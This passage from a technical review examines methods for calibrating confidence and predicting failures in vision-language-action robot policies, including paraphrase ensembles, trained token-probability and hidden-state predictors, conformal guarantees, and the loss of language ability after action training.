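1. GPT-4o-mini writes 20 rewordings of each task's instruction. "Pick up the black bowl" might become "lift the black bowl" or "grasp the black bowl".
2. Before the first action, the policy runs on the same image with each rewording, and each run gives a confidence $c_i$, the mean probability of its selected tokens.
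3. The reported confidence is the average of the 20 values.
4. The robot acts only on the original instruction, and the 20 other actions are discarded.

The method needs no labelled rollouts, but it requires 20 extra passes. Zollo and Zemel expect these to add little delay if the hardware can process them as a batch. The table compares the averaged confidence with the confidence from the original instruction alone.

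| Model and suite | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 0.088 → 0.053 | 0.150 → 0.145 | 0.533 → 0.477 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.060 → 0.036 | 0.108 → 0.105 | 0.401 → 0.361 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.151 → 0.116 | 0.207 → 0.197 | 0.707 → 0.620 |
| NORA, Spatial | 0.099 → 0.092 | 0.105 → 0.105 | 0.386 → 0.376 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 0.162 → 0.157 | 0.064 → 0.064 | 0.282 → 0.262 |
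| MolmoAct, Spatial | 0.113 → 0.114 | 0.134 → 0.134 | 0.625 → 0.583 |

For OpenVLA, ECE falls by 24 to 40%, while the Brier score falls by only 3 to 4%. The other models improve much less. MolmoAct's ECE does not improve, but its NLL does, probably because averaging lowers the few extremely high confidences that NLL penalizes most.

OpenVLA's improvement held up when Zollo and Zemel had GPT-4o-mini write the rewordings under two other sets of directions, which required the words "pick" and "place". Using more rewordings also generally reduced the error, as the arithmetic of averaging would suggest. With $\bar c$ for the average of $r$ confidences and $y$ for the outcome,

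$$(\bar c-y)^2=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}(c_i-y)^2-\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}(c_i-\bar c)^2$$

The Brier score of the averaged prediction is never worse than the mean Brier score of the individual rewordings, whether or not the differences between them are informative about the task.

### Ignorance or an inflated average?

OpenVLA's confidence is too high on these suites, so anything that lowers it will reduce ECE. To see how much of the fall in Brier score this alone explains, suppose again that confidence were constant within a suite, so that the suite's Brier score is $p(1-p)+\mathrm{ECE}^2$. The changes in ECE would then lower the Brier score by 0.0050 on Spatial, 0.0023 on Object and 0.0096 on Goal. The actual falls were 0.0049, 0.0030 and 0.0091.

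Lower average confidence therefore accounts for nearly all of OpenVLA's improvement. This estimate is rough because ECE also contains sampling noise, but it suggests that better separation of failures from successes contributed little. Across 12 cases, including the quantized versions of OpenVLA, the averaged confidence beat a constant forecast of the success rate in 3, by 0.001 or less in Brier score.

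UniVLA, by contrast, is already underconfident on Spatial, so lowering its average confidence further could not help, and the method hardly changes its scores.

Rewording an instruction changes OpenVLA's actions. Zollo and Zemel measured this by comparing the first action for each rewording with the first action for the original instruction, leaving out the gripper.

| Suite | All six motion values identical | All six within one bin | Average difference (scale from −1 to 1) | Rollouts where at least one of 20 rewordings matched exactly |
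|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 13.4% | 16.3% | 0.045 | 56.6% |
| Object | 42.7% | 45.7% | 0.022 | 84.8% |
| Goal | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.038 | 50.4% |

The second column is only about three points higher than the first, so most of the commands changed by rewording differ by more than one bin in at least one dimension. The gap would be much larger if rewording only moved values into neighbouring bins. The average difference is about three to six bins. Zollo and Zemel consider these differences limited in aggregate, and many may be harmless variations of the same approach to the object.

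The ensemble's confidence does not reflect these differences. Suppose the original instruction and ten rewordings make the policy move left with a probability of 0.9, while the other ten make it move right with a probability of 0.9. The average confidence is 0.9, the same as if they had all agreed. The method averages the certainty within each wording and leaves out the disagreement between wordings, which is the part of the entropy decomposition that would indicate ignorance.

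The confidences are also for actions that the robot never takes. The wording of each LIBERO task is fixed in training, so any rewording is somewhat unfamiliar to the policy and may make it less certain in every rollout, whether or not the original instruction would have worked.

The monitor could capture disagreement by averaging the probability of the original action across the rewordings, instead of averaging the policy's confidence in each new action. In the example with left and right, if these are the only two options, the average would be 0.5 instead of 0.9. Even so, disagreement between reworded instructions was only a weak early warning in Li and colleagues' test on OpenVLA-OFT.

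## Training a failure predictor on token probabilities

Every token score so far applies a fixed formula, such as a mean or a maximum, to the policy's probabilities. When such a score does no better than guessing, either the probabilities contain no sign of the failure or the formula discards it. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* gives one reason the formula might be at fault: an average over a whole rollout can hide a short burst of uncertainty. Two groups have tested whether the formula is the problem by training a small network directly on the probabilities, using rollouts with known outcomes.

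### INSIGHT's four features

Karli and colleagues built INSIGHT to decide, before each action chunk, whether $\pi_0$-FAST should go ahead or ask a person for help. They fine-tuned the policy on 80,419 recorded action steps from 17 tasks in a toy kitchen. The robot was an xArm7, which was not in the policy's original training data.

For each token in a chunk, INSIGHT computes the entropy, the negative log-probability of the chosen token, and two further estimates that treat the logits as evidence. These two use a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. Its parameters $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$ act like counts. Large counts mean that the probabilities of the $K$ options are well established, and small counts mean that they could be almost anything. INSIGHT uses the $K$ largest logits as the parameters. With $\alpha_0$ for their sum, the aleatoric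 and epistemic estimates are

$$\mathrm{AU}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\bigl[\psi(\alpha_k+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\bigr],\qquad \mathrm{EU}=\frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. AU is the average entropy of the distributions that the Dirichlet allows. EU shrinks as the evidence grows.

Suppose the two largest logits are 10 and 10 in one scene and 1 and 1 in another. In both scenes, softmax over these two options gives each a probability of 50%, so the entropy is 0.69 nats. EU is 0.09 in the first scene and 0.50 in the second because it depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax removes.

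The overall height of the logits may not mean much, however. The cross-entropy loss does not depend on it, so training does not force high logits to go with plentiful data. Whether EU reflects a lack of knowledge is therefore an empirical question. Karli and colleagues report no test with any of the four features removed, so their results do not show what the Dirichlet estimates add to plain entropy.

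### Step labels and episode labels

A transformer with about 300,000 parameters takes the four numbers for every token in a chunk and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Its training labels come from an expert who reviewed the rollouts one step at a time, where a step is one inference and the chunk it produces. The expert marked a step as needing help if the action did not contribute to progress on the task, a judgement that Karli and colleagues acknowledge is subjective.

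They also trained a version with about 500,000 parameters that needs only the outcome of each episode. It computes a logit $\ell_t$ for every step and pools them into one:

$$\tilde\ell=\frac1\lambda\ln\sum_t e^{\lambda\ell_t},\qquad \lambda=6$$

This pooling behaves like a soft maximum. If fourteen steps have a logit of −3 and one has a logit of 2, the pooled value is 2.0, while the average is −2.7. The network can therefore predict a failure from a single high-logit step without anyone labeling that step.

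For testing, the researchers recorded 160 rollouts of four tasks in familiar scenes, such as lifting a carrot or putting a pot in the sink. Another 469 rollouts covered the same tasks with objects that were in new places or orientations, or that the policy had not encountered. They compared the transformers with an entropy threshold, set by conformal prediction to miss at most 20% of cases needing help.

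Each cell below gives the accuracy and then the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that were correct and the share of cases needing help that the predictor caught. The columns show whether the test counted steps or whole episodes. The last row is calculated from the share of cases that needed help, as implied by the reported figures.

| Predictor | Familiar scenes, steps | Familiar scenes, episodes | Changed scenes, steps | Changed scenes, episodes |
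|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, step labels | 0.887 / 0.782 | 0.756 / 0.752 | 0.686 / 0.532 | 0.751 / 0.821 |
| Transformer, episode labels | 0.762 / 0.288 | 0.812 / 0.751 | 0.592 / 0.167 | 0.670 / 0.686 |
| Entropy threshold, step labels | 0.484 / 0.450 | 0.450 / 0.603 | 0.499 / 0.562 | 0.631 / 0.773 |
| Entropy threshold, episode labels | 0.502 / 0.442 | 0.738 / 0.710 | 0.575 / 0.163 | 0.590 / 0.672 |
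| Always ask for help | 0.27 / 0.43 | 0.45 / 0.60 | 0.43 / 0.60 | 0.63 / 0.77 |

In familiar scenes, the step-labelled transformer is far better than the entropy threshold at picking out the steps where the robot needs help, and the threshold hardly improves on a robot that always asks for help. This is good evidence that the fixed entropy score discards usable information.

An entropy threshold performs almost as well as the transformers when the test scores whole episodes. Set on episode labels, the threshold has an F1 score of 0.710, compared with about 0.75 for both transformers, and the scores vary by 0.11 to 0.15 between test folds of 16 rollouts. Entropy alone may be nearly enough to predict whether an attempt will go wrong at some point, at least in scenes like those used for calibration.

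In changed scenes, no predictor has a higher step-level F1 score than always asking for help. At the episode level, only the step-labelled transformer scores higher, with an F1 of 0.821 against 0.77 for always asking for help.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to entropy, because a threshold set to miss at most 20% of cases will produce many false alarms. An AUROC would compare the scores across all thresholds, but the study does not report one.

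Karli and colleagues conclude that uncertainty in these models is "inherently temporal". However, the step-labelled transformer processes each chunk without access to earlier steps, so its advantage must come from the pattern across the tokens of a single chunk. That pattern includes the number of tokens. FAST produces more tokens for abrupt movements, so the transformer may partly be detecting jerky commands.

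### When the alarms came

A separate analysis covered the timing and frequency of alarms. An episode had about 15 steps.

| Predictor | First alarm in failed episodes (step) | Steps with an alarm, failed episodes | Steps with an alarm, successful episodes | Alarms per successful episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy threshold, episode labels | 6.9 | 11.8% | 3.1% | 0.46 |
| Transformer, step labels | 5.6 | 47.2% | 4.7% | 0.71 |
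| Transformer, episode labels | 7.9 | 10.5% | 0.8% | 0.12 |

The step-labelled transformer raised four times as many alarms in failed episodes as the entropy threshold. Most of these would not matter in use, because a person would step in after the first one. That first alarm came only 1.3 steps earlier than the entropy threshold's, which is less than the threshold's variation between folds (2.3 steps). The transformer also interrupted successful episodes about 1.5 times as often as the threshold. The episode-labelled transformer rarely interrupted successful episodes but was the slowest to react.

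The entropy threshold's low alarm rate is consistent with its results in the changed scenes, where it caught 9.7% of the steps needing help, but not with those in the familiar scenes, where it caught 76%. The 11.8% figure therefore describes one setting of the threshold and does not measure how informative entropy is.

### The best forecast is the policy's value function

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (April 2026) addresses what a predictor should output partway through a task. Let $h_t$ be everything available up to step $t$, $Y$ the final outcome (1 for success) and $f(h_t)$ the forecast. The paper evaluates forecasts with the sequential Brier score, the average of $(f(h_t)-Y)^2$ over rollouts.

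Write $v=P(Y=1\mid h_t)$ for the true chance of success given the history. The outcome is 1 with probability $v$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected error for that history is

$$v(1-f)^2+(1-v)f^2=(f-v)^2+v(1-v)$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast, so the error is smallest when $f=v$, meaning that the forecast at every step is the probability of eventual success given what has happened so far.

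If the robot receives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, its expected future reward is $1\cdot v+0\cdot(1-v)=v$. In reinforcement learning, this expected reward is the policy's value function, so methods for estimating value functions can calibrate a robot's confidence.

One such method uses the relation between neighbouring steps. The chance of success now is the average of the chances after whatever happens next:

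$$v(h_t)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(h_{t+1})\mid h_t\bigr]$$

Suppose a grasp holds 90% of the time and then leads to success in 80% of cases, while a missed grasp leads to success in 10%. Before the grasp, the chance of success is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.1=0.73$. Temporal-difference learning trains the network to satisfy this relation by moving each forecast towards the next one, and only the last forecast towards the outcome $y$:

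$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\bigl(f_\theta(h_t)-f_{\theta^-}(h_{t+1})\bigr)^2+\bigl(f_\theta(h_T)-y\bigr)^2$$

Here $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the network's weights, held fixed between occasional updates so that the target does not change at every step.

The usual alternative to temporal-difference training is to train every forecast on the rollout's final outcome. The first step of a 520-step failure is then labelled a failure, even though the robot had done nothing wrong by that point. Suppose only two rollouts begin with the bowl in an unusual place. Both pass through a later situation from which 60 of 100 rollouts succeed, but both fail. Training on outcomes pushes the predicted chance of success from the unusual start towards 0. Temporal-difference training pushes it towards 0.6, which is the better estimate if the later situation contains everything that affects the outcome.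 If the starting place still affects the outcome and the network no longer retains that information, 0.6 is too high.

### Token probabilities against hidden states

The study tested whether a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, could predict failure from token probabilities alone. For OpenVLA, the network receives the ten highest probabilities in each of the seven action dimensions, or 70 numbers per step. It does not receive the bins these probabilities belong to, so it can use how certain the policy is but not where the arm is going.

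The team reused *SAFE*'s published recordings from two real robots and ran its own LIBERO-10 rollouts. The table gives AUROCs on tasks held out from training, averaged over 21 task splits. Within each task, all rollouts again have the same length. UniVLA here uses FAST tokens and is not the learned-code model of the same name in earlier sections.

| Policy and setting | Best fixed token score | Token probabilities, trained on outcomes | Token probabilities, temporal-difference | Hidden states, *SAFE*'s two-layer classifier | Hidden states, temporal-difference LSTM |
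|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX arm | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, Franka arm | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On LIBERO-10, OpenVLA's token probabilities predict failure at near chance with fixed formulas but reach 0.73 when a network learns how to combine them, so the formulas were losing information. *SAFE*'s hidden-state classifier was also trained on labelled failures, and once the token probabilities get the same training, hidden states no longer do better on this benchmark.

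On the real arms, by contrast, the best hidden-state predictors outperform token probabilities, reaching 0.83 versus 0.73 on the WidowX and 0.68 versus 0.57 on the Franka. A predictor may gain on LIBERO-10 by recognizing which tasks are hard, but it cannot gain this way on the Franka arm because every task there has equal numbers of successful and failed recordings. This may explain the different result, though the Franka arm also differs in its policy checkpoint and surroundings.

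In two of the three simulated settings, the two training methods differ by a point or less, so most of the improvement comes from training on labelled rollouts, whichever method is used. Temporal-difference learning matters more for UniVLA and the WidowX arm. However, applying it to a two-layer network on hidden states lowered AUROC on new tasks in all six benchmarks compared with ordinary training on outcomes. The token predictors' results vary by 4 to 13 points between task splits, so small differences in the table mean little.

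The forecasts are better calibrated than raw token scores. For OpenVLA on new LIBERO-10 tasks, their sequential Brier score is 0.197, where a constant forecast would score about 0.25 (lower is better). The token predictor does worse than a constant forecast on UniVLA, which succeeds in 90.6% of its rollouts. A constant forecast of that rate would score 0.085, and the predictor scored 0.107.

The team also used the predictor to choose actions. At each step, OpenVLA sampled ten candidate actions, a simulator computed the result of each, and the robot executed the one with the best forecast. On three new tasks, the success rate rose by 13 percentage points to 55%. Searching only when the forecast was poor saved almost half of the extra computation but slightly reduced the gain. Outside a simulator, the method would need a model that predicts what each action will do.

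### Scoring familiarity with VLAConf

VLAConf, a method by Huang and colleagues, predicts failures from the policy's internal features instead of token probabilities, so it also works on flow-matching policies. It needs labelled failures only at the end.

VLAConf first estimates how often successful demonstrations visited a situation like the present one. For each step of each demonstration, the researchers draw a vector of $d$ random coin flips, each +1 or −1, and train a small network to predict them from the features. The flips are unpredictable, so the best the network can do for a situation that occurred $n$ times is to output the average of its $n$ vectors. Averages of random signs shrink towards zero, and the expected squared length of the output $q$ is

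$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\|q\|^2}{d}\right]=\frac1n$$

A situation that occurred four times gets a score of 0.25, and one that occurred a hundred times gets 0.01. Similar situations share the network's weights, so the score approximates a count even for scenes that never occurred in exactly the same form. The network also receives the step number, because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but suspicious after it. VLAConf then takes the average or maximum of the scores so far and converts it to a probability by Platt scaling on labelled rollouts.

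Huang and colleagues measured Brier scores for OpenVLA-OFT during execution and averaged them over three LIBERO suites. VLAConf scored 0.107, raw token confidence 0.176, and recalibrated paraphrase confidence 0.165. A constant forecast for each suite would score about 0.167, so the token methods are again no better than a constant.

Without the step number, however, VLAConf scores 0.166, which is also no better, so the source of the gain is doubtful. The measurement comes from the halfway point of the rollouts. If this means half of each rollout's own length, the step number alone helps predict the outcome, because failed rollouts run longer. Huang and colleagues include a time-based baseline only in a test of expert assistance.

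In that test, on LIBERO-Goal with the flow-matching policy $\pi_{0.5}$, the robot could hand control to an expert policy once per attempt, for up to four action chunks. Without help, it succeeded in 88.7% of 300 attempts. Handing over in the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence raised this to 94.7%, compared with 91.0% for handing over at a fixed time in 9% of attempts. With about three times as much help, handing over at a fixed time did better, at 94.0% against 92.0%. The analysis was retrospective, and the researchers selected the low-confidence attempts using complete trajectories, which a live system could not do.

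### What the guarantees cover

Conformal prediction can give a formal guarantee, but what the guarantee covers differs between methods. *ReconVLA* (Chen, Lyu and Beksi, 2026) described a framework that adds conformal prediction to a policy without retraining it. According to its abstract, the framework applied the technique directly to action-token outputs. The current version of the paper, retitled *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026), no longer uses tokens and attaches the method to $\pi_0$, which produces continuous actions.

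SentryVLA samples several action chunks for the same scene and trains a network to predict how far each one lies from what the demonstrator did. The network predicts a high quantile of this distance, so it tends to overestimate. SentryVLA then adds a correction to every prediction, equal to a high quantile of the amounts by which the true distance exceeded the predicted one on held-out data. If the correction is 0.05 and the network predicts 0.20, the upper bound on the distance is 0.25. The robot executes the chunk with the lowest bound.

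For a sampled candidate with features $x$ and true distance $d$, the bound $U(x)$ satisfies

$$P\bigl(d\le U(x)\bigr)\ge1-\alpha$$

as long as the new sample and the held-out samples are exchangeable. The guarantee applies to one candidate drawn at random and not to the one the robot picks. Choosing the lowest of several predictions favours candidates whose distance the network has underestimated, so the bound may fail more often for the action that the robot executes. The correction is also the same for every candidate, so it has no effect on which one wins.

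A second monitor in SentryVLA measures how far the policy's internal state lies from those in successful runs. It has no guarantee.

| Method | What the guarantee limits | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| INSIGHT's entropy threshold | The share of cases needing help that it misses (at most 20%) | New cases resemble the calibration cases |
| Temporal-difference predictor with a conformal threshold | The share of successful rollouts that trigger an alarm | New successes resemble the calibration successes |
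| SentryVLA's action bound | How often a sampled action lies further from the demonstrator's than the bound | New samples resemble the calibration samples |
| VLAConf | Nothing | Familiar situations succeed more often, and the labelled rollouts match current conditions |

None of them limits both missed failures and false alarms. A predictor can easily meet INSIGHT's limit on missed cases by constantly asking for help. When tested on episodes, the entropy threshold set on step labels flagged every episode, so its accuracy equalled the failure rate. In changed scenes, it missed 25% of the steps needing help, more than the promised 20%.

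The temporal-difference study found a similar weakness on new LIBERO tasks, where the share of successes that triggered an alarm differed from the chosen rate. The difference was smaller for predictors that used probabilities than for those that used hidden states.

SentryVLA's guarantee concerns distance from a demonstrator, not failure. A robot can succeed by a different route, or follow the demonstrated path with an empty gripper and fail.

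### The price of labelled failures

Training a predictor takes little computation, but collecting the data is resource-intensive. On one RTX 5090 graphics card, the temporal-difference token predictor for OpenVLA trained in 97 seconds, about a third longer than with ordinary training.

Step labels take the most work. INSIGHT's 629 real rollouts required over 9,000 expert judgements, at about 15 steps per episode. Episode labels take no human effort in a simulator and little on a real robot, but collecting failures on a real robot risks breakage.

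The temporal-difference study gives an idea of how many failures a predictor needs in training. As failed rollouts were removed from the training set, AUROC on new tasks fell from 0.83 with all the failures to 0.77 with 30% of them and 0.59 with 10%. The caption names $\pi_0$-FAST, but the figures for the full training set match those of the hidden-state predictor for $\pi_0$, a policy that succeeds in 82% of its LIBERO-10 rollouts. If the results are for $\pi_0$, the 210 training rollouts contained about 37 failures, and the predictor still worked with about 11 but hardly worked with four. A predictor trained on token probabilities may need more or fewer.

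Labels also become outdated when the policy is fine-tuned. The value function is specific to one policy, so fine-tuning changes both the quantity the predictor is supposed to estimate and the token probabilities it receives as input.

Two experiments give conflicting evidence on how much this matters. Karli and colleagues applied predictors trained on the xArm7 to 500 simulated LIBERO-10 rollouts of a second copy of $\pi_0$-FAST that they had fine-tuned on LIBERO's demonstrations. The predictor trained on step labels from all 629 real rollouts had an accuracy of 0.820 and an F1 score of 0.748, compared with 0.936 and 0.918 for one trained on the simulated rollouts. Training on only the 160 familiar-scene rollouts gave an F1 score of 0.512, lower than the 0.57 from always asking for help. Karli and colleagues conclude that token-level features remain stable across environments and checkpoints.

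In the temporal-difference study, a failure predictor trained on token probabilities from OpenVLA's LIBERO-10 rollouts had an AUROC of 0.54 and a Brier score of 0.413 when tested on the WidowX arm, compared with 0.73 and 0.192 for a predictor trained on WidowX recordings.

Episode length may explain part of the disagreement. Longer LIBERO failures give a predictor more chances to raise an alarm, and Karli and colleagues do not describe cutting the rollouts to a common length. If alarms were independent and the false-alarm rate were 4.7% per step, as in their successful real episodes, a 15-step episode would have a 51% chance of at least one alarm and a 30-step episode a 76% chance. The WidowX rollouts all have the same length, so differences in length cannot help a predictor there.

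Both experiments changed the robot, the tasks and the policy at once. Neither tested the more common and milder change, another round of fine-tuning with the same robot and tasks. Karli and colleagues have this change in mind, since they want the robot to ask for help, learn from the answer and be fine-tuned again. Each round would require checking the predictor again, which takes longer as the policy improves because failures become rarer. At a success rate of 95%, it takes about 220 rollouts to collect 11 failures.

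## Asking the model in words whether it will succeed

Researchers can get a confidence estimate from a language model by asking for one, without collecting any labelled failures. Because VLAs start out as vision-language models, a developer could try asking a robot policy for the same kind of estimate before it moves.

### Two ways of asking

The simplest method has the model write its confidence as text, either as a percentage or as a phrase from a fixed list. One prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows a language model a question and its own earlier answer, then asks for one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (a probability of 0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1). This scale is too coarse for a strong robot policy. UniVLA succeeded in 93 to 97% of its rollouts on each of the four LIBERO suites, so "Almost certain" would be the right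 answer for every suite.

The other method asks a yes-or-no question, such as "Will the robot complete this task?", and uses the probabilities of the two possible answers:

$$c=\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}$$

Probabilities of 0.54 for "yes" and 0.06 for "no" give a normalized confidence of 0.90. Probabilities of 0.0009 and 0.0001 give the same confidence, although that model would almost always produce some other token. The sum $p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}$ therefore shows whether the model still answers the question.

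Zollo and Zemel trace both methods to research on language models. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) measured confidence with a multiple-choice question and found large models well calibrated when the questions were suitably formatted. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in words. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that, in models trained with human feedback, stated confidence was often better calibrated than the probability the model assigned to its answer.

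Asking several times does not necessarily improve the estimate. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation* (Du, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) had a Gemini model predict a person's next action from video. For the top prediction, the confidence from a single run had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than any of three ways of combining five runs. One of these methods divides the summed confidence of the runs that name the same action by the summed confidence of all the runs, so if all five runs name the same action at a confidence of 0.2, the combined confidence is 1.

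### What action training does to question answering

A VLA can answer such a question only if its language ability survives training on robot data. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) compares the vision-language model PaliGemma with two policies built from it. The table gives percent accuracy on VQAv2, a general test of questions about images, and on three kinds of question about robot scenes. The last column averages the success rates on LIBERO's Spatial, Goal and Object suites. Aissi and colleagues made the merged models to try to restore the lost language ability.

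| Model | VQAv2 | Object state | Spatial relations | Attributes | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8 | 44.4 | 21.7 | 32.4 | 0 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST | 9.9 | 15.5 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 80.0 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 8.2 | 8.8 | 0 | 0 | 91.3 |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, merged | 28.9 | 29.7 | 14.1 | 17.2 | 71.4 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, merged | 48.7 | 32.3 | 17.3 | 19.5 | 90.2 |

The questions about object state matter most for failure detection, because predicting success depends on facts such as whether the gripper is holding the bowl. $\pi_0$-FAST lost about two thirds of PaliGemma's accuracy on these questions. PaliGemma answered fewer than half of them correctly, so even a policy that kept all of its accuracy might give poor answers about its own progress.

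*TwinBrainVLA* (Yu, Lian and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme loss. After training on robot data alone, the vision-language model Qwen3-VL's score on the POPE benchmark fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image, so random answers would score about 50%. A score near zero suggests that the model had almost stopped producing recognizable yes-or-no answers, which the second method of asking needs.

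Yu and colleagues found that training on equal amounts of robot data and ordinary question answering did not prevent the decline. $\pi_{0.5}$ was also trained on both, and it still scored lower on VQAv2 than $\pi_0$-FAST.

*Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) reports that OpenVLA does much worse than its base model in nearly every domain of knowledge, especially traffic signs, arrows, public information and weather. Only colour knowledge was preserved. The paper suggests that a VLA loses knowledge that its robot data do not exercise, and that colour is retained because it helps the robot find objects. If so, a VLA may also lose the ability to judge success, because its demonstrations contain few or no failures.

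*ChatVLA* (2025) attributes the damage to two causes. Training on robot data alone makes the model lose conversational and visual understanding, and the representations needed for action and for understanding may compete for the same parameters. The baseline policy in *LangForce* could no longer converse coherently even when the prompt contained only text.

### Training that keeps the language ability

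Several remedies protect the vision-language model from the part of the network that produces movement. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) starts from a backbone with an attached action expert, a smaller network that generates continuous movements by flow matching. The expert reads the backbone's features, but the method stops the expert's training errors from changing the backbone's weights. The paper notes that this makes sense only if the backbone also learns to predict actions as tokens. An autoregressive policy has no expert to block, and the loss on its action tokens acts directly on the backbone.

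ChatVLA gives control and understanding some separate parameters, according to the survey *Bridging Language and Action* (2023, since updated). Yu and colleagues keep a frozen copy of the vision-language model next to a trainable one. The trainable copy receives the frozen copy's features at every layer, and with Qwen2.5-VL this raised average success on four simulated tasks from 52.5% to 58.4%. The frozen copy keeps its question-answering ability by design, but it receives no information from the trainable copy, so its answer to "will this succeed?" could not reflect what the policy is about to do.

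*Actions as Language* (2025) rewrites the recorded movements as text, so that the robot data resemble the model's original training data, and fine-tunes with low-rank adapters. The resulting policy kept over 85% of its base model's performance on visual question answering. Yu and colleagues write that this approach still suffers from forgetting, which is consistent with a loss of up to 15%. Of these remedies, it is the most natural one for testing stated confidence in a token policy. Its token entropy would need careful interpretation, though, because several wordings can describe the same movement, as with the alternative spellings in FAST.

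Aissi and colleagues repair a finished policy without retraining it. For each weight matrix, they take the difference between the VLA and the original vision-language model and split it into components by singular value decomposition. They then learn how much of each component to keep:

$$W_{\text{merged}}=W_{\text{VLM}}+\sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top},\qquad 0\le\alpha_k\le1$$

Setting every $\alpha_k$ to 0 gives back the vision-language model, and setting them all to 1 gives the VLA. The coefficients were fitted on LIBERO images, with PaliGemma's captions and the VLA's actions as targets. They need to be set separately, since a plain average with 90% of the weight on $\pi_0$-FAST succeeded in only 5 to 17% of rollouts, depending on the suite.

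Merging recovered 89% of the VQAv2 accuracy that $\pi_{0.5}$ had lost and lowered its LIBERO success by about one percentage point. For $\pi_0$-FAST, it recovered 43% and lowered success by almost nine points. Aissi and colleagues suspect that $\pi_0$-FAST is harder to repair because its language and actions share one autoregressive output. The policies that provide action-token probabilities may therefore be the hardest to question in words.

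### An expectation without a test

Zollo and Zemel write that current VLAs "cannot be expected to" answer questions about their confidence, because they lack the flexible text interface of language models. The question-answering scores support this for $\pi_0$-FAST and for standard fine-tuning in general. But Zollo and Zemel did not test the claim, and a policy repaired by merging or trained on actions written as text might answer such questions better.

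Two reasons have been given why confidence methods for language models transfer badly to robots. A language model's confidence can be measured after it finishes its answer, but a robot has to give a warning early in the attempt. Methods that compare many sampled answers would also require many physical attempts on a robot. Neither objection rules out asking the model a yes-or-no question about whether it will succeed, which takes one extra pass through the network and can be repeated at any step.

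No study covered here asks an autoregressive VLA whether it will succeed and checks the answers against its rollouts. The closest is *Uncertainty in Action* (2025), which has language-model agents state their confidence in Minecraft. Those agents use a model that kept its language ability, so the results don't show how much of that ability remains after training on motor commands.

Policies do seem to contain information about success that they could report. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, predicted failures from OpenVLA's internal activations before the robot reached a state it could not recover from. *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success* (2026) trained a small readout, called a probe, on the features of unmodified policies. The probe could distinguish outcomes even when the task and time step were the same. Using it to choose among action sequences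 sampled from $\pi_{0.5}$ raised success at pushing a plate from 26.7% to 44.3% but barely changed the result for a drawer.

In both studies, researchers fitted a separate tool to extract the information. To answer in words, the policy would have to produce "yes" or "no" tokens through its own output layer. Imitation training did not train that layer to connect the features holding this information with success, so a policy can contain the information and still give a useless answer.

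### Success and value as trained outputs

Developers can train a network to output a forecast of success instead. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a value function trained on attempts that carry a success or failure label. Each step costs a reward of −1, a successful final step costs nothing, and a failed final step costs a large constant $C_{\text{fail}}$. With $p$ for the chance of success and $\bar n$ for the expected number of remaining steps, the value is

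$$v=-\bar n-(1-p)\,C_{\text{fail}}$$

Suppose $C_{\text{fail}}$ is 1,000. A value of −140 could mean certain success in 140 steps, or a 90% chance of success with 40 steps to go. Combining speed and reliability in one number is convenient for training a robot that should have both, but a failure alarm requires the success probability $p$ separately. A reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise would make the value equal to $p$, as in the temporal-difference work on calibration.

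The value function is a separate network with its own 670-million-parameter backbone. It receives the same language input as the policy and also trains on some web data to prevent overfitting. It returns the same number for a given image and instruction, even after the policy changes, until it is retrained on new attempts.

Introspection would mean that the policy's answer contains information about its own future behaviour that an outside model given the same images lacks. A trained value output can learn from labelled attempts which scenes tend to end in failure, without any such access. A success token added to the policy's vocabulary would fall in between. It could draw on the policy's features, but it would get its meaning from the labels, so it would need labelled attempts like any other trained failure predictor. *CalVLA* needs no extra token because it applies the labels to the action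 tokens.

### Vision-language models as outside judges

Vision-language models that never trained on motor commands keep their language ability, and researchers often use them to judge robots, but their judgments can be unreliable. In *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), four such models classified the outcomes of 200 rollouts from each of three policies, including $\pi_{0.5}$ and MolmoAct2. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google built for reasoning about physical scenes, averaged 51.6%, and the general-purpose Gemini 3.1 averaged 51.2%. The models had to identify why each attempt succeeded or failed, so random guessing would not score 50%. Some of the errors were still basic, and Gemini 3.1 reported contact and an attempted grasp more than half the time when the gripper had touched nothing.

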